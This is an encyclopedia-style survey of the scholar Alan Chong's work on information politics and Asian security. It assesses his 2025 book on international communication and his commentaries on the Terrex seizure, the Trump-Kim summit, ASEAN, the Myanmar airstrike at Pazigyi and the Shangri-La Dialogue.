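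### The International Politics of Communication

Chong had been interested in the theory of communication since at least 2007, when he published an article on E. H. Carr, Norman Angell and Walter Lippmann, who wrote about public opinion and foreign affairs in the first half of the twentieth century. *The International Politics of Communication* (Chong 2025) combines that interest with his work on propaganda and the internet. The University of Michigan Press published the book in March 2025, and it is free to read online. It is about what he calls information politics, the shaping of opinion with or without the consent of governments. States, terrorist groups and humanitarian agencies all practise it.

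The opening chapters of *The International Politics of Communication* follow a message from its source, such as a government or journalist, through a channel to an audience. Each has some power over the result. A source selects the facts, a television station or social media platform affects how far they spread and in what form, and an audience can ignore them or pass them on. In his summary of the book, Chong calls social media audiences "vessels" that make a message spread. The word makes them sound rather passive, although the book has a chapter on their power.

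The middle part is about community. The publisher describes the citizen who is always loyal to the nation-state as "a fiction supported by passports", because religion, ethnic history and online groups compete for the same loyalty. In his thesis, Chong had looked at this competition mainly from a government's side, and the book gives more room to the other claims. This part also covers economic development, where local culture affects how people use each new technology, and transparency, which can put outsiders "on par with insiders". Chong gives disclosure more weight here than he did in 2010, treating it as a possible shift of power.

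The last part concerns socialisation, the ways people absorb ideas about the world and their place in it. Chong includes diplomacy, online campaigns, peace education, tourism and film, as well as white, grey and black propaganda. In the usual definitions, white propaganda has an openly stated source, grey propaganda has an unclear source, and black propaganda is falsely attributed to someone else.

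Indian nationalism is one of the book's subjects, and *The Kashmir Files* (2022), a film about the flight of Hindus from the Kashmir valley around 1990, shows how the three parts fit together. Its sources were the film-makers and, in effect, the politicians who promoted it. Prime Minister Narendra Modi praised it, and several states run by his party waived the tax on tickets. Cinemas and social media carried it to audiences in India and abroad. It offered them a community based on a shared memory of suffering, and it worked as socialisation because it reached people who would never read a party manifesto. Singapore barred cinemas from showing it, saying its one-sided portrayal of Muslims could cause enmity between religious groups.

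The title of Chong's last chapter places international communication "between National Security and Cosmopolitan Community", meaning a community whose members feel loyalty or duty across borders. Singapore put security first in its ban. A cosmopolitan might answer that people of different faiths can only learn to live together if they are free to see and argue about such films. Chong's practical advice is more for readers than for censors. RSIS's *The International Politics of Communication* (2025), a report on the book's launch, describes the book's policy message as a call to "interpret and unmask" such politics and to read all texts and sights critically. That would help a sceptical viewer of a propaganda film, but it wouldn't help a minister decide when a film is dangerous enough to ban.

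Although the book covers technology from paper to social media, RSIS's list of Chong's publications includes no work devoted to artificial intelligence.

Two outside scholars anonymously reviewed the whole manuscript before the press accepted it. Since then, most public comment seems to have come from people invited by the publisher or Chong's school, RSIS. At the school's launch in June 2025, Patrick Quinton-Brown of Singapore Management University said that culture and communication had been a blind spot in international relations theory. Gulizar Haciyakupoglu, also of RSIS, pointed out that the book shows the internet helping both marginalised groups and extremists, so she questioned how far the internet makes people more equal. RSIS describes both responses as broadly positive, as one would expect at a book launch, so they are weaker evidence of the book's quality than independent journal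 reviews would be.

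## Asian security: edited books and public commentary, 2010 to 2025

Chong also writes about Asian security for readers who don't follow academic debates. Most of these pieces are RSIS commentaries of about a thousand words, often published within days of an event. Others appeared in newspapers such as *Today*, *The Jakarta Post* and *The Straits Times*. He often writes with a colleague, so not every argument is his alone.

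### Lee Kuan Yew and the Terrex vehicles

After Lee Kuan Yew's death in March 2015, Chong (2015) argued in *Lee Kuan Yew and Singapore's Foreign Policy* that Lee had kept the country viable with strategies that went against common sense. Chong traced the policy to Lee's character, which he thought was partly shaped by the shortages and brutality of the Japanese occupation. In this account, Lee assessed Singapore's position coldly and relied on his own plans only until he could persuade foreigners that they too would gain by working with Singapore.

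Chong gave an example in *Alan Chong* (2019), an interview with the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Slovakia. While Lee's party was fighting communist propaganda from Beijing, it let the state-controlled Bank of China keep its Singapore branch. This allowed trade in cheap consumer goods to continue and let Chinese Singaporeans see that the government opposed communism, not Chinese culture.

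Chong drew on Lee's autobiography, in which Lee is naturally the main actor. Another commentary from the same school, RSIS's *Singapore and Lee Kuan Yew’s Worldview* (2015), also put Lee first but gave some credit to S. Rajaratnam and to Goh Keng Swee, the defence and finance minister. Comparing leaders is a better way to find out how much one leader's character matters. Chong and Balakrishnan compared Lee with Mahathir Mohamad, the Malaysian prime minister, in *Intellectual Iconoclasm as Modernizing Foreign Policy* (2014).

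Lee had warned that great powers would sometimes put heavy pressure on a small state. On 23 November 2016, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine of the Singapore Armed Forces' Terrex armoured personnel carriers from a commercial ship. The vehicles were returning from exercises in Taiwan, which China regards as its territory. Singapore follows a One-China policy, but it has little room for exercises at home and has trained in Taiwan under a 1975 agreement. Hong Kong released the vehicles after two months.

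Nine days later, Chong and his colleague David Han argued in a piece for RSIS that the seizure looked like a deliberate move by China. Officials in the mainland port of Xiamen had detected the cargo first, but let the ship sail on and tipped off Hong Kong. A seizure in Xiamen would have been an open confrontation, while Hong Kong could treat the matter as faulty paperwork. Chong and Han thought China might have been warning Taiwan against independence, reminding Hong Kong of China's sovereignty, or pressing Singapore over the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of several ASEAN members.

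They recommended that Singapore rely on international law, stay calm and avoid "megaphone diplomacy" through the media. They also suggested carrying military equipment on warships or protected government vessels, because a commercial shipper can be pressured at every port on the way. That would have prevented this seizure, but a Singaporean warship loading armour in Taiwan would be more conspicuous than a container ship.

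There is evidence that the seizure involved both political pressure and a licensing breach. According to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, China had long kept quiet about the training in Taiwan, but after the seizure its foreign ministry publicly called on Singapore to respect the One-China principle. Loh and Ho (2017), in *The Terrex Vehicles Issue*, were blunter than Chong and Han and called the episode a reminder that "power matters". In 2019, a Hong Kong court convicted the shipping company and the ship's captain of carrying the vehicles without a licence. This breach gave China a lawful way to apply pressure.

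### The Trump-Kim summit and a region with several centres

Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore on 12 June 2018, and about 2,500 journalists covered the summit. In a commentary for RSIS eight days later, Chong treated the meeting as public diplomacy, in which governments speak directly to people in other countries. He thought summits had become "circuses" as well as places for serious talks.

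Chong paid most attention to how the organisers made Kim and Trump look equal. Both arrived in Boeing 747s, and their hotels and menus had to match. Kim chaired a state commission and was not a president, but he walked towards Trump in front of a row of alternating flags and shook hands as the head of an equal nuclear power. North Korean television later showed a forty-minute film of his trip. Trump's team had made its own video, which contrasted missiles and hunger with construction cranes and beaches suitable for resorts.

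Chong ended this piece by suggesting that some of the excitement might be misplaced. Two days later, Chong and Ong-Webb (2018) were more hopeful, writing that real diplomacy might be going on below the surface, as it had been when Richard Nixon met Mao Zedong in 1972. The SIIA, a Singaporean think tank, noted criticism that the joint statement was vague and set out no specific steps. Later events gave more support to the sceptical view. Trump and Kim's second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement, and North Korea resumed missile tests that May.

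Singapore's gains are harder to judge. Before the summit, Chong told the press that hosting it well would project soft power and win goodwill, according to a summary of his remarks by RSIS (2018). He later noted that "Singapore" became the most searched term on Google during the summit, but searches measure attention rather than attraction. In *Trump-Kim summit*, Chong and Ong-Webb (2018) made the more modest and more convincing point that a host must be able to run such an event, as well as being trusted and neutral.

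The summit fits the argument of *International Security in the Asia-Pacific*, a collection Chong edited alone and Palgrave published in 2018. Its subtitle, "Transcending ASEAN towards Transitional Polycentrism", refers to a region with several centres of authority. The book's central claim is that ASEAN and its member governments now share the work of security with other organisations and non-state actors, and that great powers may also bypass them. At the summit, two outside powers discussed nuclear weapons in Singapore, an ASEAN member, without giving ASEAN a role. The framework is Chong's, but the chapters are the work of individual contributors. It describes an untidy region reasonably well, but it covers both a loosening of state control and a return to great-power politics, so few events could count against it.

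The interest in other kinds of authority also appears in Chong's newspaper articles. He and Chang Jun Yan called for stronger global governance of aviation in *Today* in 2016 and returned to the subject in *The Jakarta Post* in January 2020, after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner.

### ASEAN between China and the United States

Chong sounded surer of ASEAN in the CEIAS interview of October 2019. He said it remained at the centre of Asian regional diplomacy by default, because no great power had found a replacement. Asked about China's Belt and Road Initiative, he said that ASEAN had no official position on it and that its members made their own deals with China. The nearest thing to a common view was the "ASEAN Outlook on the Indo-Pacific", which its leaders had approved that June. He read its title as an attempt to balance China with the United States, Japan and India.

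His best-known line from the interview, given in an answer about India, was that ASEAN "will never completely side with China", though it might praise China's actions or give them diplomatic cover. He thought India was right to see ASEAN as leverage against China.

His prediction has held so far. The Philippines has strengthened its alliance with the United States because of the South China Sea dispute, according to Modern Diplomacy's *23rd IISS Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026). Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, said in June 2025 that taking sides regardless of the issue "breeds irrelevance" (Mothership, 2025). However, the word "completely" makes the prediction a safe one, because ASEAN decides by consensus and a single member can stop it from joining China's camp. A single member can also stop it from criticising China, and China doesn't need ASEAN's full support if it can count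 on ASEAN's silence. In 2012 ASEAN's foreign ministers failed for the first time to issue a joint statement, because Cambodia, then in the chair, would not accept wording on the South China Sea.

Chong said that a full-scale war between ASEAN members was unthinkable at that stage, though he allowed for border conflicts. He called ASEAN a "pseudo security community", meaning that its members still plan for war with one another but have become much less likely to start one. In July 2025, Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days with air strikes and rockets. The fighting killed dozens of people and drove about 300,000 from their homes, and it broke out again that December. His exception covers these clashes, but they were serious enough to make the community look weaker than he had suggested.

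Chong said Singapore should work with China on trade, finance and transport but show from time to time that it was not China's puppet. He also wanted Chinese people to admit that their country had caused trouble in Southeast Asia during the Cold War. He knew of no publicly documented Chinese attempts to influence Singaporeans since then, though in 2017 Singapore had expelled Huang Jing, a China-born professor, accusing him of working with foreign agents to influence its foreign policy. The government did not name the country, but many observers assumed it was China.

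When he gave the interview, Chong had just finished editing *Critical Reflections on China's Belt and Road Initiative* (2020) with Pham Quang Minh, a Vietnamese scholar. As its title indicates, the book questions the initiative instead of promoting it. Its contributors present their own views, so Chong's approach is clearer from his other work. In 2018 he and Wu Shang-Su studied the politics of Chinese high-speed railways in Thailand and Indonesia, and in 2022 he looked for an ethic of hospitality in ancient Buddhist and Christian writings from the Silk Road. These articles suggest that the initiative could be judged by who gains from a railway or by how strangers along the route treat each other.

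### The Pazigyi airstrike

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and a civil war followed. On 11 April 2023 the army's aircraft bombed a gathering in the village of Pazigyi. Early reports put the death toll at more than 100, and The Diplomat's *ASEAN’s Defective Approach to the Crisis in Myanmar* (2023) later put it at 168.

Chong and his colleague Anthony Toh, the first author, argued in RSIS's *The Airstrike on Pazigyi* (2023) that ASEAN had failed to protect civilians because its members treated the war in Myanmar as an internal affair. Some members also had economic interests there, or feared that intervention would invite criticism of their own political systems. Toh and Chong recommended that ASEAN use its Charter, which commits members to human rights and welfare, to extend its humanitarian work from natural disasters to armed violence. They did not ask it to abandon its rule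 against interference.

Toh and Chong pointed out that ASEAN had stretched the rule before. Its members accepted one another's help in fighting the forest fires that cover the region in haze. After the financial crisis of 1997, they agreed to monitor one another's economies for signs of trouble. They later set up a centre to coordinate disaster relief, which avoids disputes over sovereignty by working mainly through each country's own disaster agency.

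These precedents are weaker than they look because they all depended on the affected government's consent. Governments usually want help with a fire or a currency crisis, but in Pazigyi the government itself carried out the bombing. Toh and Chong themselves recalled that Myanmar's generals had delayed ASEAN aid even after a cyclone in 2008. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2023) also thought ASEAN's options were "severely limited", given its attachment to sovereignty and consensus.

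ASEAN has not moved far in the direction they recommended. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking ASEAN Values* (2026) counts more than 135 attacks since December 2024 by small, cheap aircraft (paramotors and gyrocopters) on targets that included schools and hospitals. It describes ASEAN as unable to go beyond statements of concern.

Chong's third edited book, *Asian Military Evolutions* (Bristol University Press, 2023), co-edited with Nicole Jenne, is about relations between soldiers and civilian leaders in Asia. Western theorists usually hold that a professional army should stay out of politics and obey civilians. The plural "Evolutions" suggests the book's main idea, that Asian armies have developed in several ways and not towards one Western model. The contributors wrote the country studies, but Chong had already published on the subject. In a 2016 article, he and Samuel Chan examined how Singapore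 militarises civilians to prepare them for a crisis. Myanmar is an extreme case of the opposite process, in which soldiers took over civilian government.

### Taylor Swift's concerts

In March 2024 the American singer Taylor Swift gave six concerts in Singapore, her only stop in Southeast Asia. Thailand's prime minister, Srettha Thavisin, had claimed that Singapore paid up to US$2.8 million a show to keep her from performing elsewhere in the region. Joey Salceda, a Philippine congressman, said this was "not what good neighbours do" (Lim, *Bad blood unlikely*, *South China Morning Post*). Singapore's culture minister, Edwin Tong, told parliament that the grant was nowhere near as high as people speculated, but would not reveal the amount (Fortune, 2024).

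According to NTU's *Bad blood unlikely* (2024), Chong agreed with another analyst that Singapore's ties with its neighbours could survive the quarrel, and he distinguished one lawmaker's complaint from a statement by the Philippine foreign minister or tourism secretary. Srettha later said he had spoken of Singapore "with admiration" (Singapore Management University, 2024), so Chong's lack of concern seems justified.

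In *Taylor Swift’s Singapore Shows Reveal Stiff Competition for Live Concerts*, published in *The Straits Times* on 6 March, Chong (2024) described the quarrel as part of a wider contest to attract famous performers. He drew on topics from his forthcoming book on communication. Singapore offered money to bring Swift, which is not soft power in Nye's sense, so the Singapore Management University article is wrong to credit soft power with securing the concerts. Any soft power came afterwards, if visitors who came for the singer left with a better opinion of the country.

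### The Shangri-La Dialogue, 2024 and 2025

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, made a surprise visit to the Shangri-La Dialogue in June 2024. He wanted Asian governments to attend a peace conference in Switzerland later that month, and accused Russia of pressing them to stay away. Chong argued in *Volodymyr Zelensky at Shangri-La* (RSIS, 2024) that there were "no more bystanders", because a violation of one state's borders affects the security of all. He recommended what he called candid multilateralism, in which governments state their disagreements openly to keep them from turning into fighting.

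In his 2010 commentary on WikiLeaks, Chong had stressed the value of confidential talks. The two positions are compatible, because the Dialogue includes both public speeches and private meetings, such as the one in 2024 between the American and Chinese defence ministers. But the frankness had limited results. China did not attend the Swiss conference, and Indonesia and Thailand attended but did not sign its final statement. Several Asian governments evidently thought they could remain bystanders.

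At the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue, Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, called the threat from China "imminent" and urged Asian allies to spend more on defence, as European countries had promised. In RSIS's *Shangri-La Dialogue 2025* (2025), Chong called Hegseth's language provocative and often hostile. He contrasted it with speeches by Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, who credited peace in Southeast Asia to cooperation, and by the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, who defended international law. Chong sided with Chan Chun Sing, who wanted Singapore to stand on principle and keep talking to both powers. Chong advised states to keep talking and building trust.

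Regional reactions to Hegseth's speech varied. Liow (2025), in *The US at the Shangri-La Dialogue 2025*, thought regional governments welcomed his promise of deterrence because it came without the moral lectures of earlier American policy. Chong's own report gives this view some support, since Chan praised Hegseth's frankness and the American commitment to stay in the region.

As of June 2026, RSIS's list of Chong's work had nothing from that year, and the latest commentary on it was his piece on the 2025 meeting. Hegseth spoke at the Dialogue again in May 2026, as did ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn. Modern Diplomacy wrote that the contrast between their speeches suggested the United States and most of Southeast Asia, except perhaps the Philippines, may be diverging on security.
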